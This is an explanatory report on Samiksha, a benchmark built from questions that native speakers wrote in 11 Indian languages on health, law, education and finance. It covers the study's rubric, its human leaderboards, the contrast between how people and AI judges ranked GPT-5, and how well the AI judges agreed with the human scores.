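# Samiksha: community-sourced evaluation of language models in India

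## What is Samiksha, and where do its questions come from?

Samiksha is a programme that tests language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on questions from everyday life in India. Native speakers of Indian languages write the questions and judge the models' answers. Three organisations run it: Karya, which pays people in India for digital work; Microsoft Research India, a laboratory in Bengaluru; and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works to give the public a say in how AI is developed and governed. The name is a Sanskrit word for a careful review or investigation.

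The partners ran a pilot between June and August 2025 on healthcare questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. In early 2026, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues reported the main study in *Samiksha*. It covered 23,785 questions in 11 languages on healthcare, law, education and finance.

### What ordinary benchmarks miss

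A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, which developers use to compare models. Many familiar benchmarks were first written in English and can be translated to test a model in Hindi or Tamil, but Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) point out in *PARIKSHA* that translation loses linguistic and cultural context. They also warn that popular benchmarks are available on the open web. A model may have seen the questions during training, in which case a high score partly measures memory.

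Exam papers are another common source of questions. MedMCQA, a large medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical entrance exams, and a version called MedMCQA-Indic translates them into Indian languages. *BhashaBench V1* (2025) contains 74,166 question-and-answer pairs from government and professional exams, in English and Hindi only. Exam questions have the advantage that a computer can mark them, because each has a right answer. But they test whether a model knows what a doctor or an official has to know, and someone who opens a chatbot at home usually wants something else. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark on Indian culture that covers 12 languages and ten areas of knowledge. OpenAI built it with domain experts, so specialists decide what to ask there too.

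In one Samiksha question, a Kannada speaker who has diabetes and is tired of taking tablets asks how to keep the disease in check without them. The writer uses the everyday Kannada name for diabetes, "sugar disease", and spells the words roughly as people say them. An exam question on the same disease might give a patient's age and blood-sugar readings and ask for the right drug. It would leave out the difficulty here, which is that this person has a treatment and doesn't want it. It would also state the type of diabetes, the name of the tablets and how high the sugar runs, all of which the writer omits. A useful answer has to deal with those gaps and take the reluctance seriously, without encouraging the person to stop treatment. That would be hard to test with a multiple-choice question. The Samiksha researchers wrote no reference answers, and human evaluators score the replies against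 a rubric, a written set of criteria.

### The partners and an earlier project

Karya recruited the question writers and managed their work. It had 134,565 workers on its platform by January 2026, 58.1% of them women, according to its *End of The Year 2025* (2025). Microsoft Research India advised on method and, in the main study, ran the automated evaluations and analysed the results. CIP shaped the community-centred design, which relies on civil society organisations (CSOs), non-profits that work directly with communities.

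The first announcement of the pilot, Collective Intelligence Project's *Jhilmil*, gives two reasons for going through CSOs. They know both the subject and the local setting, and they have their own interest in influencing how companies and governments develop AI. However, they have very little time, and Hamna and colleagues found the pilot's CSOs willing to talk for a few hours but unable to write questions and model answers in bulk. Samiksha therefore takes its topics from CSOs and uses paid workers to write in bulk.

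Microsoft and Karya had already worked together on Samiksha's predecessor, Pariksha, which Watts and colleagues describe. Pariksha gathered 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in 10 Indian languages, but it used only 20 questions per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. Native speakers on the research team and at Karya wrote them. Some were not specific to India, such as a finance question asking for the difference between a debit card and a credit card. Watts and colleagues planned to let evaluators write their own questions later. Sunayana Sitaram, who worked on both projects, describes Samiksha on her Microsoft Research page as an expansion of Pariksha.

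### From interviews to questions

Question collection starts with the CSOs. For the main study, researchers emailed organisations in the four domains, and each one that took part chose a representative. Two researchers held each interview, with one leading the conversation and the other taking notes because they made no recordings. The interviews were mostly in English, with some Hindi, Marathi or Malayalam. Seven of the CSOs had already deployed a chatbot, so their representatives could describe what people type into it.

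The pilot's interview guide covers whom people usually turn to with health questions and whether reliance on AI or the internet has led to harm. The representative also reviews a few hypothetical queries and names the "green flags and red flags" in a chatbot's possible reply. Hamna and colleagues first planned to collect ready-made pairs of questions and ideal answers, but they soon switched to freer discussion. They kept interviewing until no new points came up.

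CSOs told the researchers that women in particular may find it easier to ask a chatbot a sensitive question than to ask a relative. The researchers therefore kept reproductive health on the list of topics and let writers skip any topic they preferred to avoid.

The researchers then coded the notes, labelling the recurring points and grouping them. In the pilot this gave 15 topics, which they merged into eight themes. The main study has eight themes in each domain, plus a catch-all category. The legal themes include family and marriage, workplace rights, and property and inheritance. For each theme the researchers wrote a few example questions in Indian English. In one, a patient wants to change gynaecologists without making it awkward, because her current one tells her mother everything.

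Karya then trained the data workers, the papers' term for the people it pays to write questions and judge answers. Language experts translated the training material into every language of the study. The material explained what a chatbot is, how it differs from a search engine, and what mistakes it tends to make. Trainers asked workers to think about their own lives and write about things they were curious about. They ruled out textbook phrasing, series of questions that follow one pattern, and questions that only ask what a topic covers. Each language team had a coordinator who commented on individual drafts. This help mattered because the pilot's workers were used to recording speech and translating, and found such an open task hard at first.

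Language experts made the final check. Each question had to be understandable, on topic and reasonably detailed, and could not identify a person. It could not come directly from an example, and each worker's questions had to differ from one another. The experts rejected questions that read like an exam paper, were too generic or contained the name of the topic. Bhat and colleagues do not say how many questions failed, so it is hard to know how much this check changed the set.

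### The pilot

Five healthcare CSOs took part in the pilot: ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and KhushiBaby. Four already had a chatbot in use. None was paid for its time.

Karya recruited 15 question writers, five for each language. They wrote 270 questions per language, or 810 in all, which the researchers put to the models. The pay was Rs 10 per question and Rs 20 per evaluation of an answer. Writers averaged 54 questions each, which earned them about Rs 540, a little over six US dollars. Bhat and colleagues state that Karya pays well above the Indian minimum wage, but neither paper reports how long a question took to write, so readers can't work out an hourly rate for this task.

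The same workers also produced 780 questions that the researchers never used, by adapting 260 English questions from the logs of a working chatbot into each of the three languages. Hamna and colleagues say they dropped these partly because many came from the middle of a longer conversation and did not work well on their own. They also say the questions contained less detail than the newly written ones and mentioned medicines and government schemes that might not carry over to another language or region. Some needed specialist knowledge to translate. One person had asked how to take "the shadow pill", which is probably a literal translation of Chhaya, the name of a contraceptive that Indian public clinics supply.

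These reasons are sensible, but the 780 were the only questions in the project that people were known to have typed into a chatbot because they wanted an answer.

### The main study

| | Pariksha | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| Subjects | Health, finance, culture | Healthcare | Healthcare, law, education, finance |
| Questions | 200 | 810 | 23,785 |
| Question writers | Native speakers on the research team and at Karya | 15 data workers | Data workers, number unpublished |

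The main study covers Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu and Indian English. It omits Odia, which was in Pariksha. Each combination of language and domain has at least 500 questions, and 540 on average. Workers wrote the questions separately in each language, so the Tamil questions are not translations of the Hindi ones. In one Marathi question, someone whose family wants them to become a doctor, but who prefers computing, asks how to decide. A Punjabi question asks which office to contact when a pension is late.

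Because the quotas are nearly equal, the results for Assamese are based on about as many questions as the results for Hindi. But Hindi has many times more speakers, so an average over the whole set does not describe the average Indian user.

The diabetes question and a Hindi question about cooking for a household of all ages appear in the printed samples of both the pilot and the main study. The larger set therefore seems to include at least some of the pilot's questions.

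The first results came out before the paper. Karya, the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft Research India held the *Samiksha Roundtable on Building Evaluation Frameworks for a Safer and Inclusive AI* in Bengaluru on 15 December 2025, and Karya dates the launch of the results to that month's pre-summit event. The paper is undated, but it cites a report accessed on 13 February 2026. The pilot paper appeared at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference, where Hamna and colleagues received an Honorable Mention Award.

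Published figures for the programme differ slightly. Bhat and colleagues report interviews with 14 CSOs, but their breakdown (four in healthcare, four in law, three in finance, two in education) adds up to 13. A January 2026 blog post by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, gives more than 25,000 questions and six domains. The post cites agriculture as an example of a domain, but the main study has no agriculture questions, so CIP may have counted material that the researchers left out of the published set, though this is a guess. The figure of 23,785 questions is safer to use because it fits the reported average of about 540 questions for each of the 44 combinations of language and domain. There is a smaller mismatch over Pariksha, for which Sitaram's Microsoft Research page gives 29 models and the paper gives 30.

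### How far the questions represent real use

Samiksha's claim to improve on exam benchmarks depends on its questions resembling those that Indian users ask chatbots. This is easier to check for the pilot, because Hamna and colleagues published details of its question writers. The 15 writers, 11 women and four men, were between 19 and 36 years old. All of them used chatbots regularly, and 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education. They may be a fair sample of the people who already use chatbots in India, but they are a poor sample of the low-income and rural groups whom many CSOs serve. The absence of those groups from ordinary benchmarks is one of the main arguments for the programme.

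The writers' ages matter most for the theme of senior care. None was over 36, so none could write about old age from experience. The researchers defined the theme as looking after older family members, and their own example question comes from the child of a man who won't give up salty snacks. In one of the printed questions, a worker asks for ideas on taking better care of older people, which is also a carer's point of view.

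The example questions also influenced what people wrote. After an example about snakebite, several writers asked about rat bites. Hamna and colleagues suspect that another example, about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit, prompted a question about papaya leaves. That link is less certain, because the papaya question in their published sample is about a folk remedy for dengue. They planned a way to find near-duplicates, but noted that some repetition reflects shared concerns. For example, several people may ask about loneliness in old age because it is a common worry. The main study's rule against copying the examples partly addresses this problem.

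Urgency is harder to fix because, as Hamna and colleagues acknowledge, people who write questions from scratch tend to make calm requests for information rather than raise pressing problems. Two questions about domestic violence show the difference. In the main study's printed sample, a Malayalam speaker asks what legal protection a woman has if her husband or his family abuses her. In the scenario that opens the Collective Intelligence Project post, a woman asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who sometimes hits her and whom she does not want to send to jail. The second is the question where a bad answer could get someone hurt, but a paid writer working through a list of topics is much more likely to write the first.

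The validation rules may also make Samiksha's questions more detailed and better formed than the ones chatbots receive. In the pilot, one real user's question from the chatbot logs was just "Tell me about implants." A Samiksha validator would probably have rejected it as too generic.

As remedies, Hamna and colleagues propose adding questions from chatbot logs and online forums, where urgent cases are more common. They would let workers expand or even redirect the log questions instead of translating them faithfully. They would also ask CSOs which topics and styles of question are most frequent in practice, and find a way to pay them for deeper involvement. Little of this appears in the main study. Bhat and colleagues describe only questions that workers wrote from scratch, and the CSOs were again unpaid.

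Bhat and colleagues don't report how many writers took part in the main study, or their ages, genders, education levels or locations. Karya's figures for its whole workforce can't fill the gap, since the pilot's small and highly educated group also came from Karya. The training hints at a broader mix in the main study, because it introduced workers to chatbots by comparing them with search tools that many already knew, which a team of regular chatbot users would not have needed. The missing locations matter because Bhat and colleagues define a community as a group that often shares a place, such as a village or a city neighbourhood. On drinking water, for example, one community needs to know about testing a well and another about the cost of a municipal connection. The published dataset description sorts questions by language and domain, but a language like Hindi or Bengali is spoken in a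 great many villages and neighbourhoods, so the language label doesn't show which of these communities a question came from.

The best available check would be to compare the questions with the logs of the seven CSOs that already run chatbots. Neither paper reports such a comparison.

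## How do community evaluators score the answers, and what did they find?

Samiksha does not use reference answers, mainly because most of its questions have no single right answer. Hamna and colleagues also say that writing good reference answers on health takes a lot of expert time, and that the project could not give this work to people without medical training. They also worried that official answers would bring back the institutional outlook they were trying to avoid.

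The CSOs set the criteria for a good answer. In the pilot, they wanted a chatbot to start by asking for missing details, use familiar words, and reassure people without prescribing treatment. One CSO accepted a slightly optimistic answer as long as it sent the person to a clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The criterion about missing details was the hardest to apply because Samiksha tests one question and one reply, so a model that asks for details never receives them.

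### The four measures

Pilot evaluators rated each answer's clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness as "yes", "somewhat" or "no", and recorded a spoken reason for each rating. They found accuracy hard to judge and the recordings slow. They also gave top marks for relevance and completeness so often that the researchers learned little from those ratings. For the main study, Bhat and colleagues replaced accuracy with trust, added a measure of local knowledge and gave evaluators lists of specific faults to look for. Evaluators now record a spoken reason only for the local knowledge rating.

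| Measure | What the evaluator chooses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Any that apply: irrelevant material; question not fully answered; repetitive or too long; too short or missing important details | No fault 3, one fault 2, two or more 1 |
| Language | Any that apply: spelling or grammar mistakes; bad choice of words; poor flow; meaning hard to understand | No fault 3, one fault 2, two or more 1 |
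| Trust | One of: would trust it completely; would trust it after checking; would want an expert to check it | 3, 2 or 1 |
| Local knowledge | One of: complete, partial or no understanding of the local context; unable to judge | 3, 2 or 1; "unable to judge" is −1 |

An answer's overall score is the average of its four scores. For example, an answer might score 2 for being too long, 3 for being well written, 2 because the evaluator would check it before trusting it, and 3 for showing a full understanding of the local context. Its overall score would be 2.5.

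Evaluators choose "unable to judge", which is scored −1, when nobody would ask the question where they live. Bhat and colleagues do not say whether they left these cases out of the average. If they included them, an otherwise perfect answer would score 2 instead of 3 for a reason unrelated to the model.

Counting faults is simple but crude, since one spelling mistake lowers the score as much as a text that is hard to understand. The trust measure gives the lowest score when an evaluator wants a doctor or lawyer to check the answer, even though that is often sensible. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because a wrong answer that sounds convincing can get a 3. The main study did not check whether the answers were correct, apart from a small exercise with experts.

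### Choosing between two answers

Standalone evaluation, described above, scores one answer at a time. In comparative evaluation, a data worker sees two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one, or chooses "both good" or "both bad". Workers in the pilot found this quicker and easier than scoring. They were given no instructions on what makes an answer good, so they followed their own preference. Bhat and colleagues list no criteria for the human comparisons in the main study either.

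The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Watts and colleagues had already modelled Pariksha's comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. In the standard Elo formula, the probability that people prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

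The formula gives 50% when the ratings are equal and 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, when A is 100 points ahead. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. The formula doesn't specify how to treat a pair in which both answers are bad. Such a pair could be counted as a draw or left out, and Bhat and colleagues do not say which they chose.

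### The two leaderboards

The researchers asked each model to answer the question in the same language, in at most 400 words. Human evaluators scored answers from 14 of the 17 models. The researchers left out the other three because their output was poor. For example, one answered in Roman letters instead of the Indian script. The averages below therefore cover only models that could produce usable text.

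Evaluators made 31,898 standalone evaluations, about 4,000 for each of five models and about 1,000 for each of the rest. The mean score was 2.57 out of 3. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest at 2.68, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest at about 2.43.

| Measure | Best model | Worst model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Aya-expanse-32B | 0.23 |
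| Language | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-5 | 0.26 |
| Trust | Qwen3-Next-Instruct | GPT-5 | Smaller; figure not given |
| Local knowledge | Kimi-K2-Instruct | Aya-expanse-32B | 0.30 |
| Overall | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | GPT-5 | 0.25 |

The overall score averages four measures, so a gap of 0.25 amounts to one extra point lost on every answer, which could be an additional language fault. Aya did poorly because its developer, Cohere, supports only two of the 11 languages, English and Hindi.

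The comparative leaderboard looks quite different. Google's Gemma-3-27B came first, winning 54.5% of its comparisons, with GPT-5 a close second and Qwen3-Next-Instruct third. Aya came last, winning 28.1%.

Evaluators marked both answers as bad in 23.8% of comparisons, even though they could have picked the less bad one. They marked both as good in only 0.6%, but good pairs may have been more common than that, because evaluators who liked both answers could still pick a favourite.

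This is compatible with an average of 2.57 out of 3 because flawed answers can still get middling scores. An answer scores 2.25 if it has no content or language faults and the evaluator would trust it after checking, but it shows no understanding of the local context. The standalone leaderboard's colour key marks scores from 2.20 to 2.40 as mid-tier and scores above 2.40 as high. By that key, even GPT-5, in last place, performed well. The "both bad" figure is probably a better guide to how often people were dissatisfied.

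### Why GPT-5 came both last and second

Bhat and colleagues do not discuss the contrast between GPT-5's two rankings. In their conclusions, they say human evaluators ranked it very low, which is true only of the standalone scores.

The most likely explanation is that counting faults and choosing a favourite are different tasks. The researchers found that GPT-5's answers looked complete but were wordy, full of jargon and abbreviations, and contained too little advice that fits India. One question in Indian English describes a contract worker whose salary was never put in writing and who feels unable to quit. GPT-5 suggested raising the matter with HR, resigning and claiming unpaid wages, but its answer included too little on what was realistic for someone in that position. An evaluator with a checklist can mark such an answer down several times, yet may still prefer it in a side-by-side comparison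 if it covers more ground than the other answer.

GPT-5 ranked last for language, which fits this account. It also ranked last for trust, which fits less well, since one would expect people to prefer answers they trust.

Hamna and colleagues note that comparisons can reveal differences that are hard to see when scores are all very high. That could change the order of models with nearly equal scores, but GPT-5 was more than two standard deviations below the average model. The −1 code can't be the whole cause either, because it never applies to language or trust. Differences in the samples or the handling of "both bad" pairs might have contributed. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would take GPT-5 answers that went through both tasks and check whether evaluators preferred the ones they had marked down.

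### Differences between languages and subjects

Models differed more from one language to another than from one subject to another. In Assamese, the language in the set with the fewest digital resources, the best and worst models were 0.73 apart, compared with 0.17 in Kannada. The choice of model therefore matters much more for Assamese speakers than for Kannada speakers. Part of the Assamese gap comes from Aya, which ranked last and does not officially support the language.

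Answers on education and finance averaged 2.65, law 2.62 and healthcare 2.58. Healthcare also had the most "both bad" pairs, and evaluators trusted its answers less. Legal answers more often left out something important, and they could get low marks for trust despite good scores for content and language. The weakest topics were chronic illness in healthcare, family and marriage in law, and national and international finance.

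The four subject averages are all above the overall mean of 2.57, so the researchers must have calculated them differently from the overall mean. The subject figures may give more weight to the five models with the most evaluations, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Bhat and colleagues also compare average Elo ratings, and report the highest averages for Assamese and education and the lowest for Gujarati and healthcare. These averages can't show which language or subject is harder. Under the standard Elo rules, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the average over all models stays at its starting value. If every model became much worse in Gujarati, people would still prefer some answers to others, and the average would not change. Any differences in the averages must come from how the researchers set up the calculation.

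The share of "both bad" pairs is more informative because it can rise when all the models do badly. It was highest in Tamil, at 39.3%, but Tamil speakers may have asked harder questions or judged more strictly. OpenAI warns against comparing languages on IndQA because its questions also differ between languages.

### How answers failed

To understand the scores, the researchers examined 4,749 evaluations of five models' answers, each judged by two people. Some Bengali answers were about the wrong country. One person asked why paying the electricity bill online saved a little money and whether it was safe. The answer named the Bangladeshi payment services bKash, Nagad and Rocket instead of Indian options such as UPI or PhonePe. Another person asked whether an employee could get paid leave for training and received an answer based on Bangladeshi labour law.

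Guessing Bangladesh was reasonable, because the models had not been told where the user was and Bengali has more speakers there than in India. The same kind of guess worked well in Marathi, where evaluators praised an answer about buying a house because it covered the rules in Maharashtra, where most Marathi speakers live. The local knowledge score therefore depends partly on how easily a model can guess the user's location from the language.

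Someone asked in Kannada what facilities the primary health centre in their village offered and whether it performed surgery. The model didn't have the village's location, but it introduced a general list with words like "At our village Primary Health Center", as if describing that particular centre. Bhat and colleagues accept that models can't be expected to answer such local questions without a location, and say that a follow-up question would have been better. They plan separate tests for these cases. Under the current rubric, an evaluator could fairly mark a follow-up question as not fully answering, so a model that did what the CSOs advised might lose points.

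A Malayalam answer on breastfeeding received a low score even though its medical advice was careful. A user had asked what to eat and whether any medicine was needed to increase milk. The model named two drugs, mentioned their side effects and said not to take them without a prescription. The researchers describe the answer as full of jargon and hard for the user to relate to. That is a real communication problem in a reply to a new mother, but neither the low score nor the prescription warning establishes whether the medical content was right.

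### What the experts added

The researchers also held online workshops with 11 experts from six CSOs, covering healthcare, education and finance but not law. The experts rated a small set of answers for usefulness, accuracy and safety, and cultural sensitivity, and then discussed them.

The healthcare experts said a chatbot should not prescribe, give dosages or write long descriptions. In urgent cases, they said, it should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside a visit to the doctor, because people who are afraid of a diagnosis will take the easier option. A CSO from Nagaland, in north-east India, pointed out that models kept recommending digital and AI courses, while young people there generally hoped to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. Finance experts said the answers assumed a bank account and knowledge of financial terms, which many low-income rural women do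 not have. They wanted the chatbot to find out first why someone needed money and how much.

Like the pilot's CSOs, experts in all three subjects wanted chatbots to ask questions before giving advice. Most of the answers they saw were in English, so the workshops provide little evidence about answer quality in the other ten languages.

In its January 2026 post, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says that the partners took a representative sample of community evaluations back to experts, and that this confirmed that evaluators understood the criteria consistently and that their assessments matched expert judgment. Bhat and colleagues describe experts rating only a few selected answers, and give no figures comparing those ratings with the data workers'. CIP may have had an unpublished exercise in mind, since its post also lists criteria close to the pilot's, including accuracy. Until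 the partners publish such an exercise, there is no good evidence that experts would agree with the community's scores.

### How firm the rankings are

Bhat and colleagues report 30,510 standalone evaluations and 54,009 comparisons that two people judged. When they built separate leaderboards from the two sets of judgments, the top three models came out in the same order, while evaluators disagreed moderately about the middle. This is reassuring about the top three, but it doesn't show how often two people agreed on an answer. Averaging thousands of scores can produce the same ranking even when evaluators disagree about many individual answers. The researchers give no rate of agreement, nor a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. They do report that finance had the most disagreement. For example, one evaluator gave an answer about home loans high marks for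 trust and local knowledge, and the other gave it low ones.

The main study's leaderboards also lack confidence intervals, although Hamna and colleagues published them for average scores in the pilot. If the overall scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, slightly below the pilot's 0.54 for completeness, its most variable measure, then a model with 1,000 evaluations would have a margin of error of roughly 0.03. GPT-5's deficit of 0.25 is far too large to be sampling error. But with 1,000 evaluations spread over 11 languages, each language has only about 90, and the margin grows to about 0.10. The standard deviation between models' overall scores is only 0.06, so many rankings within a single language could easily change with a new sample.

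The true margins are probably wider, because one strict evaluator may have scored many answers. The pilot had 23 evaluators, 12 of whom had also written questions, but the number of evaluators in the main study is unpublished. Bhat and colleagues give a total of 150,000 judgments, while Sitaram's Microsoft Research page gives 100,000, perhaps from an earlier stage. The paper is inconsistent about which model human evaluators scored highest in all four subjects, naming Qwen3-235B-Instruct in one place and Qwen3-235B-Base in another.

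The results cover models released in 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 from August 2025 and a version of Kimi-K2 from that September. GPT-5 was the only closed model tested. The researchers preferred models they could run themselves, so that the questions would not leak to developers, and they did not test Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

No newer Samiksha leaderboard appears to be public. India has other human-judged rankings, such as *Indic LLM-Arena*, a crowd-sourced leaderboard from AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched a platform in August 2026 that tests language models and voice systems and includes Indian legal reasoning. These projects are separate from Samiksha, so their rankings are not updates to its leaderboard.

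## Do AI judges agree with the community evaluators?

An AI judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score or compare other models' answers, a method known as "LLM-as-judge". Samiksha's size makes the method attractive. Its 17 models answering 23,785 questions produce about 400,000 answers, and people in the main study scored about 8% of that number. At the pilot's rate of Rs 20 per evaluation, one human score for every answer would cost about Rs 8 million (roughly $90,000), and each new model would add almost Rs 500,000. Hamna and colleagues concluded that a benchmark meant to cover many languages and perhaps hundreds of models would need some automation.

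### The pilot's test

In the pilot, 23 native speakers scored answers from three models: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sarvam-M then judged the same answers. The researchers used Sarvam-M in both roles to see whether it would favour its own answers.

Both AI judges gave most answers nearly full marks. Human scores were lower and, relative to their average, about four times as variable. Hamna and colleagues report that people marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weak language, which the judges tended to overlook.

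The researchers measured agreement on individual answers with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The two judges correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people. A correlation of 0.13 means that a judge's scores and the human scores share less than 2% of their variation (0.13 squared). The judges agreed with people least on helpfulness, where Sarvam-M's correlation with the human scores was indistinguishable from zero.

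Even so, people and AI judges ranked the three models in roughly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. The rankings can match despite disagreement about single answers because averaging over 810 answers smooths out much of it. The match is also weak evidence of agreement, since a random order of three models would match one time in six. When evaluators compared answers side by side, Llama still came last, but people and Sarvam-M ranked Qwen3 first, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first. Sarvam-M therefore showed no sign of favouring its own answers.

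How bad a correlation of 0.13 is depends on how well people agreed with each other. If two evaluators often score the same answer differently, no judge can match both. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the pilot's data in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, but they could not calculate how well the evaluators agreed because the data pools them all without identifying them.

### Four judges and 17 models

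The main study used four judges: Qwen3-235B-Instruct, Kimi-K2-Instruct, Gemma-3-27B and Sarvam-M. All four were also among the models tested. The researchers chose models they could run on their own machines, which kept the cost down. The judges scored all 17 models one answer at a time and compared 14 of them side by side.

For the standalone scores, the prompts repeated the human rubric and told the judges to give no reasoning. Bhat and colleagues accept that a judge can't be expected to assess local knowledge properly from only a question and an answer, but they kept that measure so that both evaluations would use the same measures. The judges gave local knowledge the highest average of the four, 2.72 out of 3. On trust, they mostly chose "after checking", and the average was 2.04.

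The paper gives the number of automated evaluations as 1.6 million in some places and 1.3 million in others. The larger figure fits the design better. The judges scored 16 models in all 11 languages and a seventeenth, Param-1-2.9B, only in Hindi and Indian English. With four judges, that comes to about 1.54 million evaluations, not counting any comparisons.

GPT-5 came first on both of the judges' leaderboards. Its standalone average was 2.78, just ahead of Qwen3-235B-Instruct at 2.77, while the weakest model scored 1.58. In the comparisons, its Elo rating was 2,489, and Kimi-K2 came second with 2,143. Under the standard Elo formula, this gap means the judges would pick GPT-5's answer over Kimi-K2's about 88% of the time.

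The AI judges could recognise serious failures. They gave Aya-expanse-32B low scores in every language except English (2.76) and Hindi (2.71), the two it supports.

### Agreement and bias among the judges

On standalone scores, the judges were in exact agreement only 45% of the time on average. If that figure refers to single ratings on the three-point scale, two judges choosing at random would agree about 33% of the time. Bhat and colleagues also used a looser test and found 6% disagreement. They define disagreement as a difference of "more than two points", which is impossible on a scale of 1 to 3, so they probably meant two points or more. By that definition, a judge that finds no faults counts as agreeing with one that finds a fault. In comparisons, the judges agreed 92% of the time.

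Three of the four judges put their own model second on the leaderboard they produced. For Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 this is weak evidence of self-preference, because both also came just behind GPT-5 when the researchers combined the judges' scores. Gemma's second place is more suspicious. Watts and colleagues had found clearer self-preference in Pariksha, where GPT-4 ranked 1.4 places higher when it was the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for the same effect in the pilot's data and found none. Self-preference can't explain GPT-5's first place in the main study, because none of the four judges came from OpenAI.

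All four judges also favoured whichever answer came first in a comparison. The effect was small, and largest for Sarvam-M at 4.8%. Researchers can cancel it by running each comparison in both orders. The human evaluators showed almost no such bias.

### What a Kendall's tau of 0.27 means

To compare the human and automated rankings, Bhat and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If C is the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in the opposite order, then

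$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The overall tau between the rankings by people and by AI judges was 0.27. If that covers the 14 models with human scores and there were no ties, the two rankings put about 58 of the 91 pairs of models in the same order, compared with the 45 or 46 expected by chance. Two random rankings of 14 models would have a tau at least this far from 0 nearly one time in five, so 0.27 is weak evidence that people and AI judges agree at all.

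GPT-5 accounts for a lot of the disagreement. If the figure compares the standalone leaderboards, GPT-5 is first on one and last on the other, so all 13 pairs that include it are in the opposite order. Without GPT-5, 58 of the remaining 78 pairs are in the same order and tau rises to about 0.49.

Pariksha's figures were much higher, at 0.76 for comparisons and 0.65 for standalone scores, but the judges may not have got worse. Pariksha included small models that were easy to rank because they did badly in every language. Samiksha dropped the three weakest models before the human evaluation, and most of the other 14 had similar scores. When two models differ by less than the sampling error in the human scores, even a perfect judge will sometimes disagree with the human ranking. A tau between two separate groups of human evaluators would show how high a judge could realistically score, but Samiksha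 doesn't report one.

### The "GPT-5 paradox"

Bhat and colleagues call the contrast between how AI judges and people rate GPT-5 the "GPT-5 paradox". They suggest that AI judges favour linguistic patterns in its answers, while people consider more nuanced aspects of quality. The rankings only partly support this explanation.

| GPT-5's rank | Human evaluators | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone scores | 14th of 14 | 1st of 17 |
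| Side-by-side comparisons | 2nd of 14 | 1st of 14 |

People ranked GPT-5 second overall in the comparisons, and first in Kannada and Telugu, so its style doesn't appeal only to machines. The extreme disagreement between people and the AI judges appears only in the standalone scores, where people went through a checklist of faults. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from the scoring method, but it remains unclear why the judges, using the same checklist, didn't mark GPT-5 down.

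The AI judges may have missed faults in GPT-5's language. People ranked GPT-5 last for language, and Watts and colleagues had found that GPT-4 was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. A judge that misses awkward Tamil will score it highly even if it isn't biased towards GPT-5. A preference for long answers is a less likely cause because, although GPT-5 was wordy, the judges gave shorter answers higher scores on average. To test whether the judges missed language faults, native speakers could correct the language in some of GPT-5's answers without changing the content. If human scores rose and the judges' scores stayed the same, missed faults would be a large part of the explanation.

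The first and second places overstate how closely people and judges agreed in the comparisons, because the two groups had different tasks. People could reject both answers as bad, and often did. The judges could choose A, B or "Not sure", and their instructions were to pick a winner even if its advantage was slight. The prompt also listed helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, completeness and safety as criteria, but not local relevance. Those instructions favor GPT-5, whose answers looked complete but included too little about India. A fairer check would give both groups the same options and report a separate tau for the comparisons.

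### Showing the judges human ratings

The researchers tried to make two of the judges, Sarvam-M and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, agree more with human evaluators by adding examples of human ratings to the prompt. They included one example for each option in the rubric, all from the same language and subject as the answer under evaluation. They used only examples on which both human evaluators had agreed.

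With examples, Sarvam-M's tau with the human ranking rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth on Sarvam-M's leaderboard. Qwen3 improved only a little, but it had started closer to the human ranking. Without examples, it matched the human top three in nine of the 11 languages. Some of that agreement may be luck, since people put all four Qwen models in their top five and a judge that favours its own family would tend to do the same.

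Bhat and colleagues don't report Sarvam-M's two tau values, but an 80% rise and the significance levels they report both fit a change from 58 to 68 matching pairs out of 91. GPT-5's fall below five models that people ranked above it would account for five of the ten additional pairs. The result therefore shows that examples can shift a judge's ranking in the right direction, but not that the judge has learned what people value in general, because half of the improvement may come from one model. The judge also still ranked GPT-5 far higher than people did.

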